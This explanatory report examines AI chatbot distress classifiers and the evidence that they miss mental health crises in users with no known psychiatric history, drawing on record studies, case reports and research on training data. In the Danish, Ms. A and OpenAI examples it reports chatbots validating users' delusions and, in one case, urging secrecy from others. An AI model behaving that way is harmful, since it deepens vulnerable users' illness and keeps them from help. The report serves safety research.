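# Why Safety Classifiers Tuned on At-Risk Populations Can Miss Harm to Ordinary Users

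## What distress classifiers do and whom they are built for

A distress classifier is software that scores how likely a message or conversation is to show a mental health crisis, such as suicidal intent, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and confidence, often with little sleep). Companies that run AI chatbots use these classifiers to decide when to show a helpline number, when to hand a conversation to a more cautious model and when to bring in a person. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

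Developers need examples of distress to build and test distress classifiers. The easiest examples to find come from people already identified as at risk, such as patients and members of support forums, or from simulated crises that follow clinical categories. Some people who come to harm while using a chatbot fit none of these groups and have no diagnosis, treatment or earlier episode on record. Classifiers plausibly miss these people more often than they miss others. No published study reports a deployed classifier's misses separately for users with and without a history, so the available evidence is indirect.

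### From message to response

Suppose a user types that there is no point in going on. The classifier reads the message, alone or with some of the conversation before it, and gives it a score, say 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company that runs the chatbot has set a threshold in advance. A threshold of 0.7 would flag this message, while a threshold of 0.8 would let the conversation continue as before. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its own classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations.

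A message the classifier doesn't flag may still get a good answer, because companies also train the chat model to recognise distress and suggest help. A service therefore usually has two detectors, the separate classifier and the model that writes the replies. Public accounts often don't distinguish between them, which makes company statements about "detection" harder to interpret.

Products respond to a flag in different ways. Claude.ai shows a banner with crisis helplines. Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the banner appears for fiction centred on those themes as well as for users who may be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations from other models to safer ones partway through.

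The most elaborate route ends with a message to someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with none of the chat included. The reviewers see only what the automated system passes to them, so they can stop false alarms but can't catch conversations it failed to flag.

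A banner barely interrupts the user, so a company can show it often. The company has good reason to require stronger signs of distress before it messages someone's brother. The same conversation may therefore count as "detected" for one purpose and not for another. Thresholds can also be wrong. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

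### Hits, misses and false alarms

Lowering a threshold catches more people in crisis but flags more people who are fine. The standard measures of accuracy describe both effects. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 conversations, 100 of which show a real crisis.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

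Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision would drop sharply if crises were rarer than one in ten. The 20 people in crisis whom the classifier did not flag are the false negatives, or misses.

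Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in crisis have a psychiatric history and 20 do not. The classifier might have caught 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, which is 80% of each group. It might instead have caught 76 of the 80 and only 4 of the 20, which is 95% of one group and 20% of the other. The table would look the same in both cases. So even an accurate, published sensitivity figure for a whole service would not show how often the classifier misses ordinary users in crisis.

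Who belongs in the "Crisis" column depends on what the system is meant to do. A chatbot's classifier detects a present state in text, and the natural check is whether a trained reader would say that the conversation shows, for instance, suicidal intent. Much medical research on suicide instead predicts a future event, such as an attempt within the next six months, and the check is whether it happened. If a man writes to a chatbot only about his tax return and attempts suicide a week later, a system that predicts attempts has missed him, but a system that detects suicidal language has made no error, because his messages contained none. A classifier can therefore do its own job perfectly and still not protect people whose trouble does not show in what they type, or does not show yet.

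### Three meanings of "no history"

"No history" can mean that a user had never received a psychiatric diagnosis of any kind. It can also mean only that the user had no earlier episode of the condition in question, as when someone with long-treated anxiety becomes manic for the first time at forty. Or it can mean that the user had disclosed nothing to the system, as when a woman with two hospital stays for psychosis opens a new account and asks for recipes. Here, a "user with no known history" is someone whose records show no diagnosis, treatment or earlier episode before the harm.

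The companies describe classifiers that work on conversations, not medical files. If the software uses only conversations, the lack of a diagnosis can cause a miss only indirectly. People who have never been ill may describe what is happening to them in different words from patients and forum members, and a classifier trained on the latter may score them too low. Or the system may give weight to what an account has disclosed before, which would make it more likely to miss a first crisis.

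Some evidence for the effect of past disclosures comes from testers rather than real users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, covers the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts with a linked parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute, which is part of the US organisation Common Sense Media, infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says. The inference is reasonable, but the number of accounts was small, and a delay before alerts start working on new accounts would produce the same pattern. If the institute is right, the system disadvantages anyone who has not yet confided in the chatbot,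 including people with long psychiatric records.

Companies have good reasons to use past conversations. In announcing grants for wellbeing research, Anthropic points out that ordinary diet and exercise advice may harm a user who has shown a history of disordered eating, and that a user in distress may not mention self-harm right away. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time so that the model can use them to interpret later requests. These notes should help, but only with users who have already shown such signs.

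### What OpenAI looked for in 2025

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its initial safeguards had "prioritized acute self-harm", and it gave an example of what this left out. A user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells the model that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, or might take the remark as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

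Many clinicians would consider mania if someone was losing sleep and believed they were invincible. Yet the user in the example is in high spirits, asks for no help and mentions neither death nor illness, so a classifier that looks for suicidal language is unlikely to give the message a high score. This is true whether the user has had five manic episodes or none, which suggests that the classifier misses the message mainly because of what it looks for, rather than whose data was used to build it. The gap may still affect people in a first episode more, because they are less likely to recognise their state and mention it.

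By October 2025 OpenAI had widened the target to include psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI says it starts with "taxonomies", detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies, which outside mental health experts review. It uses the guides to train the model and to measure how often such conversations occur. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000 and the number who had the conversations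 about suicide at 1.2 million.

These are counts of what a detector recognised. The share of users that any detector flags depends on its errors as well as on the true share of people in crisis:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

When a condition is rare, tiny differences in a detector's specificity can greatly change the estimate of how common it is. For example, if a hypothetical detector with 50% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity produced a flagged share of 0.15%, the true share would be about 0.20%. With 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the same flagged share would imply a true share of about 0.06%. OpenAI did not publish sensitivity or specificity with its estimates, or say whether it had already corrected for errors. It did warn that such conversations are hard to detect and that the numbers might change materially as its methods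 improved.

The estimates depend on definitions as much as on detection errors. OpenAI's estimate for suicide covers only users who gave explicit indicators, so it excludes anyone who only hinted, however good the detector. The company's separate estimate for messages, 0.05%, includes implicit signs. The estimates also don't separate a first episode from a long illness, so they don't show how many of these users had no known history.

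### Detection in the systems of 2026

OpenAI's more recent work is aimed at people who do not state their intentions outright. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user means to do, though the whole conversation can. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from separate conversations, and reports significant gains on every test set. This progress could help ordinary users because it relies less on an open declaration. But when OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May, it limited them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and named biology and cyber safety as possible extensions. Neither list included psychosis and mania, the areas relevant to the sleepless driver, although the model's own training does cover them.

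Anthropic makes a similar distinction. The classifier described in its December 2025 account of user wellbeing is designed to detect suicide and self-harm. The same account treats delusions as part of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, which Anthropic addresses by training and testing the model's replies. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, divides its mental health evaluations into two sections, one on suicide and self-harm and one on disordered eating.

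Both companies publish many scores, but these measure how the model replies. OpenAI's main metric, "not_unsafe", records whether the model avoided content that company policy disallows. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests with clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. These results do not measure sensitivity, because a model can reply harmlessly without recognising a crisis, or recognise one and still do too little. The latter seems to be common. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT's teen mode failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers thought were warranted.

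In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, published the broadest outside test so far. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Newer models had become much better with users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, as in creative writing or roleplay about suicide. Every simulated user was in crisis by design, so this weakness concerns how plainly a crisis shows in the text. Such a test cannot establish whether crises show less plainly in people with no known history.

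## Evidence that people with no known history are harmed

Transluce could specify that all its simulated users were in crisis, but with real users, someone has to find the people who were harmed and learn what their mental health was like before. Researchers have tried to do this with hospital records, a support group has used questionnaires, and a few psychiatrists have read their patients' chats. Some of the people they found became seriously ill while using a chatbot and had no earlier psychiatric record. But careful checks of a person's history are rare, and nobody knows what share of all those harmed had no psychiatric history. Most of the evidence concerns delusions and mania, while suicide without earlier signs has a separate, much older literature.

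### The Vanderbilt record study

The most useful numbers come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received behavioural health care at the centre, looking for words related to AI in progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand to discard chance matches, which left 73 people.

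In 28 of the 73 cases, chatbot use had made psychosis worse, and the researchers call these cases "AI psychosis". In another 17, the person had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to look for recipes. In the remaining 28, the person had delusions that involved AI but no recorded chatbot use.

| | AI psychosis (28) | Harmless use (17) | Delusions about AI, no recorded use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
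| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Outpatient treatment on record | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) | 22 (79%) |
| Psychotropic medication on record | 25 (89%) | 16 (94%) | 24 (86%) |
| Prior psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |
| Earlier suicide attempt | 5 (18%) | 7 (41%) | 9 (32%) |

In the AI psychosis group, 17 of 28 patients (60.7%) were in a first psychotic episode, significantly more than in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as the first if the treatment team recorded the AI interaction when the patient first sought or received psychiatric help for psychotic symptoms. A patient in a first psychotic episode can still have a history of other psychiatric problems, so the 60.7% figure doesn't show how many patients had no psychiatric history.

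Of the 28 patients, 24 (85.7%) had received outpatient treatment and 25 (89.3%) had taken psychotropic medication (drugs for a mental health condition), so at most three had neither. The researchers don't break these figures down for the 17 first-episode patients. But only four of the 28 had no outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 had received some. Likewise, only three had taken no medication, so at least 14 of the 17 had taken some.

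That limit holds only if the treatment came before the episode, and Bergson and colleagues do not state whether it did. For example, if a 22-year-old with no psychiatric history becomes psychotic, her doctors might prescribe an antipsychotic and book follow-up appointments. A year later, her record would show both medication and outpatient care, although she had neither when she fell ill. If the researchers counted entries like these, the number of people with no known history could be well above three. The row on hospital stays is a little clearer about timing because its label includes the word "prior". If that means before the episode, at least five of the 17 first-episode patients had already been in a psychiatric hospital for something else, and no more than 12 can have had no known history. If "prior" does not mean that, the limit is 17.

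The researchers' classification of the cases suggests a number near the low end. They used four types proposed by the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues. Three cases were "catalysts", in which the chatbot brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Another 18 were "amplifiers", in which it worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and six were "objects", in which the AI becomes the focus of the delusion. None were "coauthors", in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together, and one case fitted none of the types. A preprint of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, concludes that AI "most often exacerbated an existing condition".

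"Existing" symptoms may not be long-standing, though. Only ten of the 28 cases were not amplifiers, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients must have been. Their symptoms may have started years earlier or only the week before. The order of events is hard to reconstruct because the raters worked from clinicians' notes and did not see the chats. They agreed on the type in 83.3% of cases, but Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that the rating system has not been clinically validated.

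The high share of first episodes could also reflect what psychiatrists ask. A psychiatrist who meets a psychotic patient for the first time asks what has changed recently, but may not ask this of someone she has treated for ten years. Chatbot use would then appear more often in the notes on first episodes whether or not it did more harm there. The harmless-use group is some evidence against this, since clinicians had recorded chatbot use for those patients too and only three of the 17 were in a first episode. However, a doctor looking for the cause of a breakdown is more likely to record alarming chats than harmless ones, such as requests for recipes.

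The study is least informative about people outside psychiatry. Everyone in it had received behavioural health care at the centre, though for some this care may have begun with the episode. A man who spends a month convinced he has made a historic discovery, loses his job and recovers at home does not appear in the data, and neither does a patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots. The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the patients, and Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's figure is five times as high, covers a week instead of more than three years, and counts signs in text among users in general, most of whom have never been to a psychiatric clinic.

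Other clinicians have seen few such cases. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, recalls that news coverage led him to expect a wave of patients, which never came. His experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt count. Bergson and colleagues found 24 of their 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month for a large medical centre, so a single psychiatrist there could easily have seen none.

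### The Danish record review

A Danish team had run a similar search, though its design makes it less useful here. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings like "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed every disagreement. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Worsened delusions were the most common harm, with 11 cases.

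Eleven in 54,000 is about 0.02%, close to the Vanderbilt rate. But Aarhus University's *New research* describes the whole sample as patients with mental illness and the harm as a worsening of that illness. Because the study included only patients, it can show that chatbots may be bad for them but not how they compare with everyone else. The university also stresses that the study does not establish cause, and that some patients used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

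Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg", since the team could find only what staff had written down. He is probably right that many more exist, and the missing cases are likely to include a higher share of people with no known history, because people already in treatment have a clinician who might notice the harm and record it.

### The Human Line Project's figure

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has said that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. This is the figure that most favours the claim that ordinary users are at risk. It is unrelated to Vanderbilt's similar figure of 60.7%, which counts first episodes of psychosis among psychiatric patients.

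*Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes a group that collects cases of people harmed by chatbots. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded it after a relative with no history of mental health problems came to believe that his chatbot was sentient and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted publicly about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them reported hospital stays or deaths. By November 2025 the group had documented more than 240 cases, reported by users or by their friends or relatives. It also puts people in touch with lawyers and the media.

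The figure is poor evidence of what proportion of the people harmed had no history, because the way it was collected could inflate it. People are more likely to write about an unexpected breakdown than about one that followed twenty years of schizophrenia, and a family that already has an explanation has less reason to look for a group that blames the chatbot. The questionnaires aren't checked against medical records, and a brother filling one in may not know that his sibling took antidepressants at university. Some members are suing, and having no psychiatric history helps their case. Someone who has had symptoms for years but was never diagnosed may also answer "no history".

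The 60% figure is better evidence that such people exist. The group has about 400 members, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, so 60% would be about 240 people. Even if nine in ten of them were wrong about their past, about 24 people with no history would remain. The best-known member is Allan Brooks, an Ontario man who became convinced over three weeks with ChatGPT that he had found a mathematical formula that could bring down the world's financial systems. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, that he had no previous psychiatric diagnosis and that the episode began with his son's homework. Brooks has since sued OpenAI and become the group's first employee.

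Futurism reported that many of the conversations in a Stanford study of delusional chat logs came from the Human Line Project, so the group's figure and the study are not independent evidence.

### Patients whose doctors read the chats

Case reports cover far fewer people than record studies, but the doctors who write them can ask about a patient's past and sometimes read the whole conversation with the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first such reports, came from the University of California, San Francisco. It describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot told her that it could not replace him and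 that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital a few hours later, agitated and delusional.

The report's title accurately describes this as "new-onset" psychosis, but Ms. A is not a user with no known history in the sense used here. She had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety disorder and ADHD, took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant, and described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking. Her relapse three months later makes the chatbot's role even less clear. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was also using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement.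 In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an outside expert, the neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University, doubts that the chatbot alone caused her illness.

Danish clinicians described a much clearer case in August 2026. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, had been using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Then he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him. After he contacted several politicians, his family brought him to an emergency department. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

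Many of the usual alternative explanations don't apply to him. He took no drugs, drank little, and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. He had been under strain, with a thesis to finish, a dying relative and two parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses, but millions of people live through such periods without becoming manic. He may still have bipolar disorder, which often first appears at around his age, and seven months without symptoms can't rule out a second episode.

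His case also shows how easily a record search could miss or misclassify someone like him. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed up. His psychiatrist learned how large a part it had played only after the patient read a newspaper article about AI delusions, about six months after discharge, and contacted the journalist. The patient later explained that he was still psychotic when he left hospital and had known what to say to get out. The chat log contains no sign that ChatGPT treated his state as a concern. A classifier could have scored the conversation without appearing in the log, but the log indicates that no score led to anything he could see.

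Other reports are more ambiguous. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old whose only earlier problem was social anxiety, for which he had seen a school counsellor. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot can't have started his psychosis. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur, whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months. She also had a low-grade fever and had not slept for a week, and doctors investigated her extensively for physical illness. These reports are useful to clinicians but add little to the evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill.

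### Was a predisposition there all along?

Psychiatrists disagree about what it means when a patient has no known history. Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who reported Ms. A's case, describes three possibilities in an interview with López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an illness that has already begun, just as one of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make an illness start sooner, or become more severe, in someone predisposed to it.

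Pierre and colleagues suspect that many people who seem to have had no psychiatric problems would look different after a careful clinical interview, which might uncover an undiagnosed mild mood disorder, a relative with psychosis, recent trauma, cannabis use or long-held mystical beliefs. The patients' ages fit this view. Schizophrenia and related disorders typically emerge between the late teens and the mid-twenties, so a predisposed 20-year-old may have no psychiatric record only because symptoms have not yet appeared. Half of Vanderbilt's AI psychosis patients were under 28.

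A survey gives some idea of how many young people could have a hidden predisposition to psychosis. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a standard questionnaire on early signs of psychosis. Twenty-eight percent scored above the cutoff for elevated risk. They were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot, but among those who had, 22% of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. This difference is consistent with a hidden predisposition, but also with heavy use producing the symptoms, and a survey taken at a single moment can't tell which is right. The cutoff also picks out far more people than will ever become psychotic, since more than a quarter of young adults exceed it.

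One weakness of the case for a hidden predisposition is that it is very hard to refute. Pierre and colleagues' list of possible predisposing factors includes caffeine, lack of sleep and willingness to suspend disbelief. Almost everyone has at least one. If they all count, no patient was previously healthy, and knowing that only predisposed people are harmed would not help a chatbot company identify which users to worry about. Under a narrower definition, such as an undiagnosed disorder or a psychotic relative, the Danish student is a single counterexample.

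Pierre and colleagues do not claim that predisposition explains everything. They concluded from Ms. A's chats that the chatbot had helped form her delusions rather than merely featuring in them, as a television might. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues still listed it as an open question in *An Echo Chamber of One* (August 2026) whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no mental health history. They point out that dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals, and that nobody has comparable figures for people who use chatbots as intensively and stay well.

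### Studies that follow users over time

Finding out whether chatbots harm people with no known psychiatric history would take a study that recruits a broad sample of users, records their histories at the start, follows them for months and reports who got worse. It would also need a comparison group of light users or non-users, since some people become ill for the first time every year regardless of chatbot use. The sample would have to be very large. If one in 10,000 users had a first breakdown connected with a chatbot each year, a study of 5,000 people would probably include no cases.

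Some longitudinal work exists, but it tends to start with people who are already unwell. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of a mental health chatbot called Clare over four and eight weeks. These users had sought the service out and were highly distressed at the outset. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that track young chatbot users' symptoms and treatment over time, giving the example of a group of high-risk adolescents recruited from a psychiatric ward. The UCSF psychiatrists and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare chat logs with treatment records, again for patients with mental illness. Starting with high-risk people is practical because researchers see more bad outcomes and need fewer participants, but it again leaves out ordinary users.

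Surveys reach ordinary users, but they capture a single moment and rely on people's own impressions. In CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 13.7% of respondents reported that AI had distorted a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. That is about a thousand times 0.013%, probably because respondents counted much milder things than psychosis, such as a friend who quotes ChatGPT as an authority. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, users in a student sample and a general sample reported few negative experiences. But someone in the middle of a delusion would probably report none, because the chats can feel good at the time, as they did for the Danish student who found his exhilarating.

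### Why a detector can't rely on known history

The dispute over predisposition matters less to a company that runs a distress classifier than to a psychiatrist. Suppose a chatbot service raises an alarm more readily for users who have disclosed a mental health problem. The Danish student had nothing to disclose, whether he was healthy until ChatGPT helped make him ill or had a tendency to mania that neither he nor his doctors knew about. The service would therefore have treated him as a low-risk user during the weeks when he most needed help.

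A history-based detector could also miss patients who never mention their illness. Ms. A's chart listed three diagnoses, and most of the Vanderbilt patients had treatment on record, but a chatbot company may have known none of this. Such a detector would therefore miss more people than just those with no known history.

The two explanations differ in what a detector could find in the text. A predisposed person may show signs before any delusion forms. On her first night with GPT-4o, Ms. A had barely slept and was already looking for messages from her dead brother, so a system that checked for such signs might have flagged her within hours. Brooks started with his son's homework, and in a case like his there may be nothing to detect until the false belief has begun to grow. By then the user is likely to sound excited and sure of himself, which is not how people usually write when they ask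 for help.

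## How training data select people already known to be at risk

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as "crisis" or "no crisis", or with the name of a condition. Nobody can label the chats of a person whose breakdown went unnoticed, which is one reason the training texts come mostly from people already known to be at risk. Companies disclose little about the data behind their classifiers, so published research datasets are the best guide to how this selection works.

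### Where labelled examples come from

One method is to search social media for people who state a diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, searched Twitter for sentences such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia", removed false matches by hand and collected the posts of 412 people. For comparison they took 345 similarly active users who never mentioned schizophrenia. This method misses people who are ill but don't know it or don't say so publicly. Some of them may end up in the comparison group, which trains the classifier to treat them as healthy. The label also covers all of a person's posts. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, points out that someone with a diagnosis does not express distress in every post, so a cheerful remark about football can count as an example of illness.

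Group membership is even easier to collect. Following an earlier study, Ernala and colleagues also treated 861 followers of an American schizophrenia support organisation as people with schizophrenia, although such followers probably include carers and clinicians. On Reddit, researchers often label a post by the topical forum it appears in. The widely used SWMH dataset holds 54,412 posts from five forums, and *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) still uses a post's forum as its condition label. A woman in her first episode of illness enters such data only if she suspects what is wrong and looks for others who have it, and she will post elsewhere if she thinks she has made a great discovery.

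The choice of comparison group determines how hard the task is. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) contrasts posts from mental health forums with posts about politics, sport and travel. It cites F1 scores of about 93% to 99% on its datasets. (F1 is twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum.) But a classifier can distinguish a post about suicidal thoughts from one about travel with little ability to recognize distress.

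Clinical records give more reliable labels. Ernala and colleagues recruited 88 patients with schizophrenia, diagnosed through structured interviews, and 55 healthy people screened for psychiatric disorders. All of them donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. The patients came from psychiatric wards and clinics, so the data leave out people with schizophrenia who had not yet seen a psychiatrist. Doctors' notes are even less like what an ordinary user writes. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that estimated depression from notes on 48,594 patients, and points out that clinicians wrote these notes and did so only because the patients had appointments.

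Helplines reach people who may never have seen a psychiatrist, but only those who recognise that they need help and call. Classifiers trained on these calls usually have to distinguish at-risk callers from other callers, which is much harder than distinguishing text about suicide from text about travel. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), some models given further training on the calls labelled every call "at-risk".

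Researchers who want to avoid handling private messages can simulate them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) used a language model to play patients in 800 conversations with chatbots, based on stories from three categories: safe, self-harm and harm to others. Clinical experts then labelled 662 of the transcripts. A man who believes he has solved the mystery of prime numbers and wants to tell the world fits neither dangerous category, so he could appear in this dataset only as "safe". Simulated messages can also be too short to represent a case like his. Those in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), funded by the health company Verily, have a median length of 12 words.

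Researchers also build new datasets from old ones, which carries over the original selection of people. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) drew more than 2,000 messages from 12 public mental health datasets and sorted them into six kinds of crisis. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a review in which about 90% of the depression-detection studies relied on posts in English, which narrows the pool further.

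### Vocabulary as a shortcut

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates the labelled groups, even if it is unrelated to illness. Forum members and patients mention diagnoses, drugs and therapists far more often than other people do, so a classifier can score well by recognising these words.

In one invented message, a member of a bipolar forum asks for advice about a flight: "Diagnosed bipolar in 2019, stable on lithium. My psychiatrist says I can travel. Any tips for long flights?" In another, the writer has never been ill before but may well be manic now: "Haven't slept since Sunday and I feel amazing. I've found the pattern behind the primes. Help me write to the Fields Medal committee tonight."

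Suppose a simple classifier starts from −3 and adds a weight for each word it has learned to associate with bipolar disorder. It then turns the total *s* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In this example, the weights are 2.5 for "bipolar", 2 each for "diagnosed" and "lithium", 1.5 for "psychiatrist" and 1 for "slept". Message A totals 5 and scores 0.99, while Message B totals −2 and scores 0.12. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags the traveller and misses the person who has not slept for days.

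A test on held-out posts from the same forum would not reveal the mistake. The classifier's answer for message A matches the forum label, since its writer belongs to the bipolar group. Message B would probably not be in the data. If its writer had posted it to a mathematics forum that supplied the comparison group, it would be labeled "healthy", and training would lower the weight of words like "slept".

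Modern classifiers do more than add up words, but they can still rely on a condition's name to detect it. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested models on posts in the SWMH dataset, which come from forums on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicide. Of the anxiety posts, 69.3% contained the word "anxiety" or a closely related word. Huynh and Pham then deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and ran most of the models again.

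| Model | Anxiety F1, original posts | Anxiety F1, names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on word counts | 0.781 | 0.632 |
| MentalBERT, a small model trained on mental health text | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a language model fine-tuned on the posts | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, a general model given only instructions | 0.806 | 0.720 |

Qwen, which had been fine-tuned (trained further) on about 10,000 posts, had the largest drop in performance when the names of conditions were deleted. Without them, it detected only 42% of the anxiety posts, although 84% of the posts it labeled as anxiety were labeled correctly. This is the pattern one would expect if classifiers missed people who don't name their condition. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because "I'm so anxious" is real evidence of anxiety, and deleting the word "anxious" removes that evidence. The deletions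 also make the posts shorter and less natural.

The shortcut may matter more for psychosis than for suicide. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports that masking condition names cut F1 from 0.764 to 0.537 for schizophrenia, but only from 0.969 to 0.965 for suicidal thoughts. People can say they want to die without using a clinical term, but few people who describe a delusion call it one. The difference does not hold for every model, since Huynh and Pham's fine-tuned model lost 18 points on suicide as well.

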